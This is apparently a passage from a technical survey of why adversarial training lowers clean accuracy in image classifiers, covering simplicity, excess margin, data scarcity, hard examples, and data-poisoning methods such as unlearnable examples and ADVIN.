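A robust classifier might exist but be more complicated than the ones people train. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) assumes that robust classifiers exist, since humans seem to be robust, and constructs data on which only simple classifiers face a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

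In the first example, an input is a long list of numbers, each +1 or −1. Each number matches the label with probability 0.51, and the attacker can change every number by up to 0.5. With 40,000 numbers, their sum averages 800 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 200, so the sign of the sum is right more than 99.99% of the time. The attack can shift the sum by 20,000, which reverses the answer on almost every input.

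Rounding each number to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding them up makes the classifier exactly as accurate under attack as without one, because a +1 that the attacker has lowered to 0.5 goes back to +1. Linear classifiers can't round. Nakkiran proved that those which add up a chosen subset of the numbers have a steep trade-off between accuracy with and without an attack. One number alone gives 51% accuracy in both cases. Three numbers give 51.5% without an attack, but under attack the sum has the correct sign only if all three match the label, which happens 13% of the time.

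Under the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, each raw number is a non-robust feature and each rounded number is a robust one, though both carry the same information. A feature can therefore be fragile because of how the classifier uses it. Rounding doesn't help in the Tsipras model, because the noise is continuous and an altered value looks like an ordinary one.

The rounding step is easy to add, so Nakkiran gives a second example with no such easy fix. The input is a string of random bits plus one small number, and the label is the result of a very hard calculation on the bits. The small number reveals the label, so a standard classifier can use it and be right every time, but an attacker can erase it. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but it has to do the calculation, and for suitable calculations the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the string, which makes the classifier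 infeasible in practice.

These examples show that simplicity can cause a trade-off, but not that it does so for photographs. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks fail under adversarial training. But the WideResNet that had access to the test images fitted them almost perfectly, so insufficient capacity to fit the data is unlikely to limit networks of that size. Nakkiran allows that training may instead produce networks that are too simple, even when the architecture could represent better ones.

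### Margins larger than necessary

The margin is the distance from an image to the decision boundary. Against a test budget of 8/255, a margin just over 8/255 in every direction is enough for robustness. A larger margin adds no robustness at that budget and may put the boundary in the wrong place for images of the neighbouring class. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training widens the margin more than necessary along certain adversarial directions, and that this lowers clean accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same excess and attributes part of the trade-off to it.

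Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli propose helper-based adversarial training (HAT) as a remedy, which adds a term to the TRADES objective. HAT first finds an adversarial perturbation δ for an image x, then doubles it to make a "helper" image, x + 2δ, which lies beyond the training budget. *HALO* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, explains that the helper's label is whatever a standard network predicts for x + δ.

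Suppose x is an image of a cat and the standard network classifies x + δ as a dog. HAT trains the new network to classify x + δ as a cat, as usual, but to classify the helper example x + 2δ as a dog. The boundary then has to lie between the two points. Without the helper example, nothing in the objective keeps the boundary from moving much further out.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that HAT notably improves clean accuracy without a loss of robustness. Later figures for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, collected in *Robust Alignment*, are slightly less favourable. HAT has 59.2% clean accuracy and 23.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 55.4% and 24.5% for TRADES, although the two results come from separate experiments.

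An experiment with an oversized training budget also suggests that extra margin lowers clean accuracy. ReBAT, a 2023 training method, has an optional setting that raises the budget from 8/255 to 10/255 partway through training. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares ReBAT with and without this setting on CIFAR-10, using PreActResNet-18. The larger budget lowered clean accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6% and raised AutoAttack accuracy at the usual test budget only from 50.7% to 50.9%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in clean accuracy from training at 8/255 comes from excess margin. Measuring that would require a method that removes only the excess.

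### Easing off near the boundary

If adversarial training sometimes moves the decision boundary in unhelpful ways, it should be possible to relax the training for some images without losing robustness. *Robust Alignment* tests this on images close to the boundary. Researchers had disagreed about how to treat these images. Some gave them more weight in training, while others perturbed them less.

The experiment used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and focused on images that the network classified correctly but could be made to misclassify with a perturbation of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size. Reducing the training perturbation on these images to 0.8/255, or to zero, left robust accuracy almost unchanged, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Reducing it on the other images sharply lowered robustness. Training with full-strength perturbations on images near the decision boundary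 had therefore lowered clean accuracy while adding little robustness.

The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the image and the network's internal representation of it. Adversarial training gives every altered version of an image the same label, which pushes the network to ignore the alterations. The paper argues that the network should instead register them, as long as its final answer doesn't change. The resulting method, RAAT, makes two changes to PGD training:

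- It uses a smaller, fixed perturbation on images near the boundary.
- It makes two randomly altered copies of each image, by cropping or flipping for instance, and perturbs both adversarially. It then blends the two perturbed copies and trains the network to give the blend the same mixture of outputs that it gives the two unperturbed copies.

The table compares RAAT with ordinary PGD training. Each figure is the average of three runs.

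| Dataset and network | PGD training, clean / AutoAttack | RAAT, clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9% / 46.7% | 83.7% / 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% / 51.0% | 87.5% / 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.6% / 25.0% | 58.5% / 25.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.3% / 17.1% | 46.8% / 17.9% |

RAAT improves both clean and robust accuracy in most of these cases, so ordinary PGD training misses better classifiers that the same network could learn from the same data. Adding RAAT to ReBAT also raised clean accuracy from 82.1% to 82.8% and robust accuracy from 50.7% to 51.7%. But these gains are small compared with the loss of clean accuracy they are meant to reduce. The standard WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench has 94.8% clean accuracy, about 7 points higher than the RAAT version.

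### Changing only some of the weights

Wang and colleagues looked for the problem in the network's weights by adversarially training a vision transformer (ViT-B) that already had 96.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but no robustness. The 5% of weights with the largest gradients accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient. Setting those weights to zero after training cut robust accuracy under PGD from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.5%. Zeroing the high-gradient weights also cut clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so they matter for ordinary classification.

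This suggested that most of the changes adversarial training makes are unnecessary, and that avoiding them might preserve clean accuracy. Their method, sparse adversarial fine-tuning (SAFT), uses one pass through the training data to find the weights with the largest adversarial gradients, then trains only the top 5%. They compared it with training all the weights and with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices.

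| ViT-B on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| All weights | 85.0% | 41.2% |
| LoRA | 79.5% | 38.6% |
| SAFT | 82.6% | 41.6% |

SAFT has higher clean and robust accuracy than LoRA. Compared with training all the weights, it gains half a point of robust accuracy and loses 2.5 points of clean accuracy. On two other transformers, it does worse than full training on both measures. It does better with the TRADES objective, where clean accuracy rises from 86.2% to 87.0% and AutoAttack accuracy falls from 41.4% to 41.0%.

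With ordinary adversarial training, clean accuracy was lower when Wang and colleagues trained fewer of the weights. It was 85.0% when they trained all of them, 82.7% when they trained 7% and 81.5% when they trained 1%. If unnecessary weight changes caused the loss of clean accuracy, training fewer weights should have reduced the loss. Wang and colleagues suggest that freezing weights leaves the network less freedom to fit clean images, and they acknowledge that SAFT doesn't eliminate the trade-off.

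## The view that the cost comes from too little data

Adversarially trained networks do much better on the images they trained on than on new ones. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) describe a CIFAR-10 network that labels every training image correctly, even under attack, but has a clean accuracy of only 87.3% on test images, compared with 95.2% after standard training. The network is evidently flexible enough to be accurate and robust on the 50,000 training images. The researchers think it does worse on new images because 50,000 is too few, and that the loss of clean accuracy should disappear as the training set grows.

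Yang and colleagues saw similar gaps and blamed current training methods, but the argument about data applies even when training works perfectly. Raghunathan and colleagues construct problems in which a perfect robust predictor exists, every added example has the correct label, and training finds the best solution to its objective. Adversarial training can still raise the error on unaltered inputs in these problems.

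### How a correct example can raise the error

The same team's 2020 paper, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, reduces the problem to a regression (predicting a number instead of a class) with three features. The correct output is a fixed weighted sum of the features, with no noise. Suppose it is

y = 5x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃.

The training set contains a single example, [0, 0, 1], with the correct output 2. Many sets of weights fit it exactly, and the training method picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, which has a weight of 2 on x₃ and zero on the other features. This setup is a simple stand-in for large networks, which also have many ways to fit their training data.

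Adding the example [1, 1, 0], whose correct output is 6, means the weights on x₁ and x₂ must add up to 6. The smallest pair that does so is 3 and 3. Both weights therefore rise from 0 to 3, which moves the weight on x₁ closer to its true value of 5 but the weight on x₂ further from its true value of 1.

The effect on the clean error, here the average squared error on unaltered inputs, depends on how large each feature usually is. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, with average squares of 1 and 25 respectively.

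| Training examples | Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 1] | 0 and 0 | 5² × 1 + 1² × 25 = 50 |
| [0, 0, 1] and [1, 1, 0] | 3 and 3 | 2² × 1 + 2² × 25 = 104 |

The correctly labelled example has doubled the error. In general, if θ₁ and θ₂ are the true weights (both positive here) and λ₁ and λ₂ the average squares, the added example raises the error when

λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂).

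Here the left side is 25 × 2 = 50 and the right side is 1 × 14 = 14. If both average squares were 1, the left side would be 2, and the added example would reduce the error from 26 to 8.

The added example can also be a slightly altered copy of the original, as in adversarial training. The input [0.01, 0.01, 0.97] has the correct output 0.05 + 0.01 + 1.94 = 2, the same as [0, 0, 1]. Fitting both examples exactly still requires the first two weights to add up to 6, so they are again 3 and 3. More varied data solves the problem, because a third example such as [1, 0, 0], with output 5, determines all the weights and reduces the error to zero.

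According to the paper's general formula, the error increases because errors that used to cancel no longer do. Before the added example, the predictor's weights fell short by 5 and 1. This shortfall is the sum of (3, 3), which the new example reveals, and (2, −2), which it leaves unknown. The two parts nearly cancelled on x₂, since 3 − 2 = 1. Learning the first part removes the 234 it contributed to the error, but also removes the cancellation, which had reduced the error by 288. The error therefore rises by 54.

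The formula also shows that extra examples can't raise the clean error if every direction in the data counts equally, or if the examples together determine all the weights. A single added example also can't raise it if the part of that example not already determined by the original data points along one of the data's natural axes of variation, as [1, 0, 0] does here. A large increase is possible only when the true weights are much larger than the standard predictor's, meaning the true rule is more complicated than a simple one that already does fairly well.

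### The staircase

The team's other main example shows the same problem in curve fitting. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and a few lie slightly to one side of a whole number. The correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, so the graph is a staircase. The training outputs also include some random noise. With 40 training examples, most of them at whole numbers, standard training fits a straight line. The line is right at every whole number and slightly wrong at the rare inputs nearby.

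Adversarial training requires the same output across the width of each step, so its curve has to be flat there. This makes the curve more complicated, and the curve can make large errors where training examples are missing. If the training set covers only the steps from 0 to 4, the straight line keeps rising and correctly predicts 9 at an input of 9. The smoothest curve that is flat across step 4 stays flat afterwards and predicts 4. For one family of such problems, the 2020 paper proves that the ratio between the two clean errors grows at least as fast as the square of the number of steps.

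With 25,000 examples, the training set contains every whole number, and the adversarially trained curve is close to the true staircase. Adversarial training then gives a lower clean error than standard training, because the model has also learned the right outputs for the rare inputs. Poor optimisation can't have caused the earlier failure, because the training problem is convex and so has no poor local solutions.

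Adversarial training does not always raise clean error when data are scarce. When Raghunathan and colleagues made the true function flat instead of a staircase, adversarial training had lower clean error than standard training at every sample size, because a simple function was now also the robust one. Whether the true function for photographs is more like the staircase or the flat line is an empirical question.

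### Robust self-training

In the staircase problem, the straight line already gives the right answers at whole numbers missing from the training set. A developer could therefore use the standard predictor to label new inputs and train adversarially on those. Robust self-training, which several groups proposed in 2019, does this in two steps:

1. Apply standard training to the labelled data, and use the resulting model to label a large set of unlabelled inputs.
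2. Apply adversarial training to both sets, with a loss on the unaltered inputs as well as on the perturbed ones.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* proves that, for noiseless linear regression, robust self-training, which also uses unlabelled inputs, never has a higher clean error than standard training, and that its robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes that permitted perturbations never change the correct output and that there are enough unlabelled inputs to determine the input distribution.

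In the three-feature example, suppose the only permitted changes alter x₁ and x₂ equally and x₃ by three times as much in the opposite direction. A predictor that fits the labelled example and is unaffected by these changes must have weights on x₁ and x₂ that add up to 6. Robust self-training chooses the pair whose predictions on typical inputs are closest to those of the standard predictor. Because x₂ is usually much larger than x₁, the method gives x₁ a weight of about 5.77 and x₂ only about 0.23. The clean error is 15.4, compared with 50 for the standard predictor and 104 for the smallest weights that fit the altered copy.

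The guarantee follows from geometry. The true weights also add up to 6, so they belong to the set from which the method chooses. The method moves from the standard predictor to the nearest point in that set. Because the set is flat and contains the true weights, this move can't increase the distance to them, provided that distance is measured in the same way as clean error. Measuring it that way requires the unlabelled inputs.

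On CIFAR-10, the team used 500,000 unlabelled photographs from the Tiny Images collection. The networks below are WideResNet-28-10s, and the perturbation budget is 8/255. Robust accuracy is measured against PGD, so AutoAttack would probably give lower figures.

| Training | Extra photographs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD adversarial training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
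| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training raised both clean and robust accuracy by several points, so the extra photographs improved the achievable trade-off between them. With PGD, however, clean accuracy was still 3.4 points below that of standard training on the labelled images alone. Standard self-training is a fairer comparison because it used the same extra photographs. Measured against it, the loss was 4.6 points, down from 7.9 without the extra photographs. That reduction is uncertain because the figures for PGD adversarial training are identical to those Mądry and colleagues had published earlier, and may come from a different training set-up.

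The labels from the standard model also mattered. A method that used the extra photographs without those labels, only to penalise changes in the network's output under perturbation, reached 83.2% clean and 56.5% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower than that of TRADES without any extra data.

At smaller budgets the results are closer to the theory. With a smaller network and a budget of 2/255, clean accuracy was 94.6% with standard training, 92.7% with adversarial training and 95.2% with robust self-training. Robust accuracy rose from 77.9% with adversarial training to 83.5% with robust self-training. But the standard network was trained without the extra photographs, so the result doesn't show that robust training left clean accuracy unharmed. The paper leaves open whether enough unlabelled data could remove the trade-off completely.

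### Does the gap close as the training set grows?

If too little data causes the loss, the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training should shrink as data are added. Raghunathan et al. tested this by training on subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1,250 images up to the full training set of 50,000. The gap shrank, and they extrapolated that it should close with more data.

Tsipras and colleagues ran a similar experiment and reported the opposite trend. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training examples. The benefit shrank as they added examples, and eventually adversarial training lowered clean accuracy. In their interpretation, the altered images help as ordinary data augmentation does when data is scarce, but once there are enough examples to learn the fragile features properly, giving up those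 features becomes a disadvantage.

Part of the disagreement comes from different budgets. On CIFAR-10, the Raghunathan team used budgets of 1/255 and 2/255 because their small network couldn't fit the altered images at larger budgets. Tsipras and colleagues normally used 4/255. The Raghunathan team also gave equal weight to clean and altered images, while Tsipras and colleagues used only altered images in their main experiments.

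On the full dataset, the two sets of results agree closely once these choices match. Tsipras and colleagues also trained some networks on batches that were half clean and half altered. At a budget of 2/255, this lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 90.1%, a loss of 2.1 points. The Raghunathan team measured a loss of 1.9 points at the same budget. At 4/255, with only altered images, the loss was 5.7 points. The two teams therefore disagree mainly about what happens with fewer than 50,000 images.

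The findings conflict more sharply on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when data was scarce, most clearly on MNIST. On the full MNIST training set, their clean accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, but didn't fall at 0.1. Raghunathan and colleagues also found that adversarial training gave a lower clean error on MNIST at small sample sizes, but in their experiments standard and adversarial training converged to the same small error as the data grew. They attribute the difference between the two papers' results to starting weights that made their training work better. If that is right, at least some of the loss on MNIST came from optimisation rather than the data.

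*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* discusses a theory by Min, Chen and Karbasi in which both trends can occur in one problem. When the attacker is weak, the gap widens and then narrows as data are added, and vanishes with unlimited data. When the attacker is strong enough to change the correct answer, a gap remains however much data is added. The two teams could have measured different parts of the same curve. But Min and colleagues tested their theory only in simulations, and nobody knows where 50,000 photographs would lie on such a curve.

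The shrinking gap on CIFAR-10 is also weaker evidence than it looks. A network given standard training on 1,250 photographs makes many mistakes, and a gap measured in percentage points tends to narrow as both networks improve, even if one keeps making proportionally more mistakes than the other. With the full dataset and a budget of 2/255, adversarial training still raised the number of mistakes on clean images by about 36%, from 5.4% to 7.3% of images. The experiment also provides little evidence about the usual budget of 8/255, where the loss of clean accuracy is much larger.

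### A loss that unlimited data does not remove

In October 2026, Kumano proved that in some problems more data cannot eliminate the loss of clean accuracy. The theorem concerns linear transformers, a simplified form of the networks behind language models. A developer first trains the network adversarially on many classification tasks. The network then receives labelled examples of a new task as part of its input and uses them to classify one more input, without changing its parameters. In each task, the two classes are normal distributions of the same shape, and the tasks differ only in how the data are rotated.

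Kumano lets both the number of training tasks and the number of examples per task grow without limit. In that limit, adversarial training does not lower clean accuracy if the data vary equally in all the directions along which the class averages differ. If the data vary by different amounts in those directions, the clean error stays above the best possible value by a fixed amount for any budget above zero.

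As in the earlier two-feature example, the best robust rule cuts the weight of a low-variance feature much more than that of a high-variance feature. It gives the same answers as the best standard rule only if it shrinks every weight by the same factor, which requires equal variances.

This doesn't contradict the regression theorem, because in the regression, as in the staircase, a permitted perturbation never changes the correct answer. Two normal distributions overlap everywhere, so a perturbation can turn an input that more probably belongs to one class into one that more probably belongs to the other. Too little data can fully explain the loss of clean accuracy on photographs only if their classes don't overlap in this way, and the distances Yang and colleagues measured between sampled images don't establish whether they do.

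The same model supports part of the argument about data. Kumano considers attackers who can cancel nearly all of the difference between the class averages, and calculates how many examples the network needs to come within a fixed distance of the best possible error. In high dimensions, one example is enough for standard prediction, but robust prediction needs a number proportional to the square root of the dimension. So robustness can require more data and still reduce accuracy somewhat even when data are unlimited.

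Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers on real photographs and tested them on classes they had not seen. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, clean accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 74.6%, while robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. These experiments used finite data, so they can't show which part of the loss in clean accuracy would remain with unlimited data.

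### Synthetic images and larger networks

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, but a generative model can produce many more images like them. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes experiments in which WideResNets were trained on large synthetic datasets and tested with AutoAttack and a 40-step PGD attack. Robust accuracy rose with network size and the amount of data. Synthetic images that were statistically closer to real photographs also gave more robustness for the same amount of computation.

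According to the same summary, the improvement levels off at about 90% robust accuracy. That figure seems to be a projection, since the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench reaches only 73.71%.

The projected ceiling is partly due to attacked images that also fool people. If a change of 8 levels can alter what a person sees, the original label may no longer be correct, and a network can't learn to keep it from more data. This counts against the claim that permitted perturbations never change the right answer, although it may affect only a small share of images.

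These scaling results are strong evidence that lack of data limits robust accuracy, but weaker evidence that it causes the loss of clean accuracy, because standard networks also benefit from extra images. Someone would have to train the same architecture on the same synthetic images, with and without adversarial training, to see whether the gap in clean accuracy closes as the dataset grows.

### Hard examples

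Some training examples seem to reduce robustness, although the discussion so far has treated all examples as interchangeable. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training, then removed either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest and trained adversarially on the rest.

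| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

When the removed images were hard ones, removing a fifth of the data raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Both smaller training sets had 40,000 images, so the difference in their results comes from which images they contained. The benefit to robustness shrank at smaller training budgets. Robust accuracy improved until about 20% of the images were removed and then declined.

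Lee and colleagues argue that adversarial training can only memorise the hard images. Networks trained without the 5,000 hardest images had almost no robust accuracy on them, while networks that had those images in their training data reached up to 100%. Easy images showed no such gap, since networks could classify many of them under attack without training on them.

Another experiment used only 10,000 training images and compared the easiest with the hardest. With standard training, the easiest images gave 78.5% clean accuracy and the hardest gave 77.6%. With adversarial training, the easiest gave 61.6% clean and 39.6% robust accuracy, while the hardest gave 19.9% and 8.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. The hard images evidently contain patterns that help a network label new photographs, but hardly any that survive an attack. This fits the view of Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and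 robustness depend on different features, at least for this part of the dataset.

The theory that accompanies these experiments is less convincing. Lee and colleagues assume that a hard example contains fragile features plus a "memorisation feature", which is robust on training images and fragile on new ones. They prove that adding hard examples lowers robust accuracy, but this result depends largely on that assumption. It also depends on the classifier's score including a constant offset. Without one, the number of hard examples cancels out of their accuracy formulas.

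A developer may not have to discard the hard images. Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing on them, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others so that the network learns to answer less confidently. Robust accuracy rose about as much as it did with removal, and clean accuracy fell only slightly. When they gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels, clean accuracy fell while robust accuracy stayed about the same.

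## Poisons that lower clean accuracy, and when adversarial training resists them

Someone who controls a training set can deliberately make almost every image in it unhelpful, whereas the hard examples in CIFAR-10 are there by accident. Under standard training, availability poisons can lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to the 10% expected from guessing, even though every label is correct. Adversarial training recovers most of the lost accuracy, so the usual trade-off is reversed on poisoned data, where standard training has the lower clean accuracy.

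Many researchers see the poisoner as someone protecting their own data. A person who posts photographs online may not want strangers to train models on them, and could make them useless for training by altering them too faintly for viewers to notice. Researchers call images altered for this purpose "unlearnable examples". A developer who wants to train on the photographs without permission can use adversarial training to get around the protection.

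### Misleading shortcuts

The simplest of these poisons needs no neural network. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, add one fixed pattern of random noise to every picture of a cat, another to every picture of a dog, and so on. Each pattern is faint but the same in every image of its class, so it is easier to learn than ears or fur. A network can label the training images by the patterns alone, but it fails on test images, which don't contain them. In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this poison had a clean accuracy of 17.9% under standard training and 84.7% under adversarial training.

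Error-minimising noise, the original form of unlearnable example, is different for each image. A program alternates between training a source network on the altered images and altering the images further to lower that network's loss:

minimum over θ of the average of [ minimum over p of L(θ, x + p, y) ],

where p is the change to image x, within the poison budget. This is the objective of adversarial training with the inner maximum replaced by a minimum. Once the loss on an image is close to zero, the image gives the network almost no reason to change its parameters, so the network learns little from the visible content.

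Adversarial noise does the opposite. The poisoner uses PGD to alter each training image so that a trained network misclassifies it, often as a chosen wrong class. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) compares training on these images to training on mislabelled data. Suppose PGD adds faint cat patterns to every picture of a bird. Ilyas and colleagues labelled such pictures "cat" in their fixed-target experiment, and a new network trained on them learned to recognise real cats. The poisoner keeps the label "bird", so a new network learns to associate cat patterns with "bird" and mislabels real cats. Clean accuracy can therefore fall below chance. Random noise drawn separately for each image does little harm, because it contains no information about the class.

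Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, tested directly whether networks rely on the noise. They made a poison using only a linear classifier, which took about 40 seconds for CIFAR-10, and it lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 92.1% to 12.8%. When they added noise from randomly chosen training images to test images, the network predicted the label associated with the noise 96.4% of the time, whatever the picture showed. Several other poisons produced similar results, but for one more elaborate design the figure was only 18%, so a network's response to the noise can also depend on the image underneath.

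These poisons mostly make the poisoned images useless for training and do little to disrupt what a model learns from clean ones. When Liu and colleagues poisoned 90% of CIFAR-10, eight kinds of poison left clean accuracy between 70% and 82%, compared with 68.8% from training on the clean 10% alone. An attacker therefore has to poison nearly the whole training set to produce the very low accuracies.

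### The trade-off in reverse

Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on several poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, with the poison budget and the training budget both at 8/255. The table's last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack. DeepConfuse uses a separate network to generate its noise, and NTGA uses a mathematical approximation of very wide networks.

| Training data | Standard training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
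|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 94.23% | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Error-minimising noise | 22.72% | 83.67% | 47.25% |
| Adversarial noise | 8.60% | 77.35% | 46.13% |
| DeepConfuse | 17.22% | 81.25% | 44.79% |
| NTGA | 11.15% | 82.99% | 45.36% |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 12 points when the training images are unpoisoned, but raises it by 61 points when they contain error-minimising noise and by 69 points when they contain adversarial noise. Robust accuracy stays within about 2 points of its usual value in every case.

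The model of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and many weak ones, shows why the same method can have opposite effects. *Better Safe Than Sorry* uses a version in which every feature has a standard deviation of 1, the strong feature has mean y and each weak feature has mean 0.01y. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and the poisoner can shift each of them by 0.02, which is also the training budget. The best linear classifiers then have these clean accuracies:

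| Training data | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned, weak means 0.01y | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Weak features reversed, means −0.01y | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| Weak features strengthened, means 0.03y | 89.7% | 92.1% |

On unpoisoned data, adversarial training discards the weak features because their means are below the training budget. Those features are useful, so clean accuracy falls by 8 points. When the poisoner has reversed the weak features, they are misleading, and adversarial training again discards them and leaves the classifier with the strong feature. When the poisoner has strengthened them (a hypocritical perturbation), adversarial training in effect subtracts 0.02 from each mean, which almost exactly restores the original weights.

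### The covering argument

*Better Safe Than Sorry* also proves a guarantee that doesn't depend on this model or on how the poisoner chose the noise. If the training budget is at least as large as the poison budget, the adversarial loss on the poisoned images is an upper bound on the ordinary loss on the clean originals. The reasoning for a single image takes four steps:

1. The poisoner replaces the clean image x with x′ = x + p, where no number changes by more than ε.
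2. Subtracting p from x′ gives back x, and that change is also no larger than ε. The clean image is therefore one of the altered versions of x′ within the training budget.
3. Adversarial training uses the highest loss among all those versions, which can't be lower than the loss on any one of them. So the maximum over δ of L(θ, x′ + δ, y) is at least L(θ, x, y).
4. The same holds for every image, so it holds for the averages.

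If the poisoner raises a red value from 128 to 134, for example, training with a budget of 8 levels covers every value from 126 to 142, including the original 128. The developer never sees the clean image, but its loss can't exceed the worst loss in that range, which training lowers. The same bound applies to the number of mistakes, so a network that withstands every permitted attack on 90% of the poisoned images must classify at least 90% of the originals correctly.

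The full theorem states the same result for data distributions. It applies when the poisoned distribution can be made from the clean one by moving each example by at most ε without changing its label.

The guarantee has limits even when the budgets match. It caps the clean loss at the adversarial loss, which may be high. It covers only the clean versions of the training images, so the network still has to generalise to new ones. PGD only approximates the maximum in step 3, and a poison could exploit the difference. The bound also does not apply to robust accuracy.

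A larger training budget loosens the bound, while a smaller one removes the guarantee but is often enough in practice. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 images at four training budgets. The table gives clean accuracy for poisons with a budget of 8/255. SEP computes adversarial noise against several checkpoints from one training run.

| Training data | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
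|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 88.3% | 86.4% | 80.6% | 60.2% |
| Error-minimising noise | 87.0% | 85.9% | 80.2% | 62.5% |
| Adversarial noise | 80.6% | 83.9% | 77.8% | 60.0% |
| SEP | 80.6% | 74.3% | 72.2% | 63.2% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 29.0% | 42.8% | 82.7% | 62.9% |

Adversarial training recovers nearly all the clean accuracy lost to error-minimising noise, even with a perturbation budget a quarter of the poison's. The poisoner computed that noise without accounting for adversarial perturbations during training, and a small one can disrupt it.

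Robust error-minimising noise (REM), the poison behind "robust unlearnable examples", is a 2022 response to this weakness. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe it, the poisoner looks for noise that keeps the loss low even after an attack:

minimum over p of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + p + δ, y) ],

with a source network that is itself adversarially trained. REM holds clean accuracy to 42.8% when the training budget is 4/255. At 8/255, where the covering argument starts to apply, clean accuracy jumps to 82.7%, slightly above the figure for unpoisoned images.

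SEP behaves differently. At 8/255 it still costs about 8 points, so matching the budgets prevents a collapse without guaranteeing a full recovery.

### ADVIN

Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, set out to build a poison that adversarial training couldn't remove. Earlier poisoners had usually computed their noise on a network with standard training, so it consisted mostly of non-robust features, which adversarial training discards. Even with a poison budget of 32/255, adversarial noise from such a network had almost no effect. Noise computed the same way on an adversarially trained network lowered robust accuracy from about 50% to about 30%.

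The choice of wrong class also mattered. Pushing each image towards a random class, or towards the class that the source network found most or least likely, had little effect. Pushing all the images of one class towards the same wrong class, such as the next in the list, worked much better. Every bird picture then contains robust cat features but has the label "bird", so the new network can learn a consistent false rule, which it can't do when the targets are random.

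The final method, ADVIN, also builds the source network from scratch along with the poison. It repeats two steps:

1. Run PGD on each image to make the source network assign it to the chosen wrong class.
2. Adversarially train the source network to give the altered images those wrong labels.

The loop stops when the source network assigns 99% of the altered images to their wrong classes. The poisoner then releases the images with their correct labels. Robust accuracy was 0.6% with this loop, compared with 31.4% with a source network trained beforehand.

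The table shows results for ResNet-18 networks trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 with a training budget of 8/255. All the poisons have a budget of 32/255, and robust accuracy is accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack.

| Poison | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14% | 51.71% |
| Error-minimising noise | 73.42% | 13.34% |
| Adversarial noise | 78.83% | 47.89% |
| ADVIN | 56.52% | 0.57% |

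TRADES gave almost the same result as PGD training, with 56.5% clean and 1.7% robust accuracy. ADVIN also worked on face photographs of ten people, lowering the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 81.3% to 40.8%.

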